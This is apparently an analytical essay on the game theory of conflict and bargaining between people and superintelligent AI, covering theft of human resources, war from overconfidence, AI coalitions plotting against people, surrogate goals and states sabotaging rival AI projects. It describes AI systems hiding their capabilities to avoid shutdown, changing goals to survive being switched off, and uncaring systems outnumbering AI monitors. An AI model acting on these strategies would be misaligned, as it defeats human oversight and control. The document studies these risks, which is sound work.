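People could also protect their share by threatening damage. If a fully independent system would lose 12% of its potential output in a conflict, it would have reason to leave people the tenth they need. But if it later became ten times as productive and people could do only the same amount of damage, it would lose only 1.2%, and the threat would no longer protect that tenth.

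*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a hostile superintelligent system chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. If people can move to a rival system's territory, a system that steals too much loses its future income. Even if people are trapped, the system takes only part of what they make. They can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce no more than they need to survive.

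People can make this threat only if the system wants what they produce. If it would rather use their fields for solar panels, refusing to grow wheat gives them no leverage. Horses were in a similar position. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Refusing to work would not have kept the animals in use.

Growth might reduce the share of resources needed to support people to a tiny amount, but a system that neither needs nor cares about them still has no reason to give up even that much. If such a system can get what it wants without using anything people have, they might lose nothing, though they would have no way to stop it from taking what they have later.

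### Why bargaining between people and AI might fail

If AI systems were about as powerful as people, both the systems and people would have good reason to avoid a war. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that they may still fail to reach a deal. The argument excludes systems dramatically stronger than humanity, because they would not have to bargain with people, just as people do not have to bargain with ants. It applies best to the period before anyone has a decisive advantage.

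War can begin when both sides are too confident. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute. If the AI side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and people think they have a 60% chance, the AI side expects fighting to get it 56% of the original total, and people expect 48%. These shares add up to 104%, so no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from war.

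Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely because the two sides would never have fought before. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, weapons that kill people may do nothing to software, and AI systems sometimes behave unpredictably in new situations. Uncertainty alone needn't cause a war, since two sides that both underestimate their own chances will reach a deal more easily. But people may be overconfident if they think of AI systems as tools that could never fight back.

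A deal might also fail because one side is growing stronger, as with Fearon's rising country and its neighbour. An AI system might improve far more suddenly than any country has. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI system becomes a little better at winning the next dispute if people allow it to improve itself a little, and much weaker if it accepts an off switch.

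People therefore have reason to act early, but only if they can tell how capable a system is. Mohseni shows that if people would stop any system they knew to be highly capable, even a system that shared their goals could have reason to hide its ability so that it could keep running and do more good. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that people who expect a system to turn on them will try to shut it down first, and that a system that foresees this has less to gain from waiting to turn on them.

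The two sides might find it hard to limit a war once it had started. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes agreed on a limit without discussing it, such as not crossing a river or not using nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there may be no obvious limit for both sides to respect.

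His proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how quickly they grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. These might help two sides of similar strength. A much stronger AI system would keep to such arrangements only if it still benefited from them or cared about them.

### AI systems that limit one another

If a superintelligent system has equals, those other AI systems could compete with it or join a coalition against it even if people no longer could. But fear of the others may also make a system more aggressive. The forum post *Defect or Cooperate* describes a hypothetical case in which ten AI systems can share all resources equally or each try to seize everything. If one system is sure that none of the others will succeed in seizing everything, its expected share from cooperating is 10%. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that another will succeed,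 its expected share falls to 2%, so it should try to seize everything itself if its chance of success is above 2%.

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström suggested in 2020 that competition and bargaining might change the goals of AI systems. They imagine a system that cares only about paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want. It now cares less about paperclips, but it expects to make more of them because the programmers let it survive.

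This solves the commitment problem only if others can inspect the system's goals and be sure that the system won't change them back. Miller and colleagues thought that AI systems in a very competitive environment might end up with nearly the same goals, because those goals would work best for dealing with others. They also said that this did not weaken the arguments that AI is dangerous. A system that mostly has to satisfy other AI systems may have little reason to adopt goals that people like.

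Competition could also change which systems are common. In Mohseni's model, systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose systems that care about people leave them 10% of the resources, and systems that don't leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems, they must take more than 20% of the resources of each one they catch to stop uncaring systems from spreading. Taking 40% is enough, but if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, the uncaring systems still take over once they make up more than half of it.

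Conflict among AI systems might be disastrous for people even if no system deliberately attacked them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* sets out a research programme on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between such systems. If AI systems could read each other's code, they might be able to make promises that people can't. They might also make binding threats, and if two systems committed themselves to incompatible demands, both would have to carry out their threats.

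One proposal in the agenda is to give an AI system a "surrogate goal", a harmless goal added so that the system responds to threats against it as strongly as to threats against its real goals. For example, the system might want to prevent the destruction of a particular metal ball. A blackmailer could then threaten the ball instead of a city, and if bargaining failed, the world would lose only the ball. For this to work, the blackmailer has to believe that the system cares about the ball. The system must also not give in to threats more often than before, or it will attract more of them.

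AI systems might instead combine against people. Suppose ten systems each hold 5% of the world's resources and people hold the rest. If the systems took the people's half and divided it equally, each would have 10%. If a failed plot would leave them with nothing, systems that value resources in proportion to their amount should join only if the chance of success is above 50%. People could offer another 2% of the resources to any system that revealed the plot. The plot would then need a chance of success above 70% to be worth joining, and a single informer could ruin it.

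The weaker systems might also refuse to join if they expected the strongest to turn on them afterwards, as happened with the members of the junta. But these obstacles disappear if the ten systems are copies with the same goal, because none would gain by betraying the others. Systems with different goals might overcome these obstacles by jointly building a successor that pursued a compromise between their goals. People could be left out of such a deal even if they had previously succeeded in playing the systems off against each other.

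### States that sabotage each other's AI projects

States may have the best chance of limiting a superintelligent system before anyone builds it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state would stop a rival from gaining complete dominance through AI if it could. In a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at such dominance. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. To make this situation more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that states build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

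Nuclear deterrence threatens an attacker with destruction afterwards, but sabotage has to stop an AI project before it succeeds, because a state with a decisive advantage could prevent retaliation. States must therefore detect the danger in time. In 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that governments may not be able to see how close a rival is to succeeding, and that sabotage may not stop it. Training in a huge data centre is hard to hide, but a discovery that lets a smaller data centre do the same work might not be visible. A state could also spread its computers over many sites or put them underground to protect them from sabotage.

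Another objection is that sabotage might start a war, which makes the threat of it less convincing. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's project will leave it with nothing. Sabotage would reduce this to 8%, but carries a 10% risk of a war that would destroy the state. The state's chance of keeping what it has is 80% if it does nothing and about 83% if it sabotages the project, so it should do so. If it thought the original danger was only 10%, and sabotage would reduce that by the same proportion, to 4%, then sabotage would lower its chance from 90% to about 86%. A rival could therefore continue without being sabotaged as long as other states believed its project was not very dangerous, and it would have a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

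Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal deters governments and companies, not the AI system itself. If a state secretly finished building the system, its rivals could no longer use threats to prevent that. Their threats might still influence the state, but only while it could control the system.
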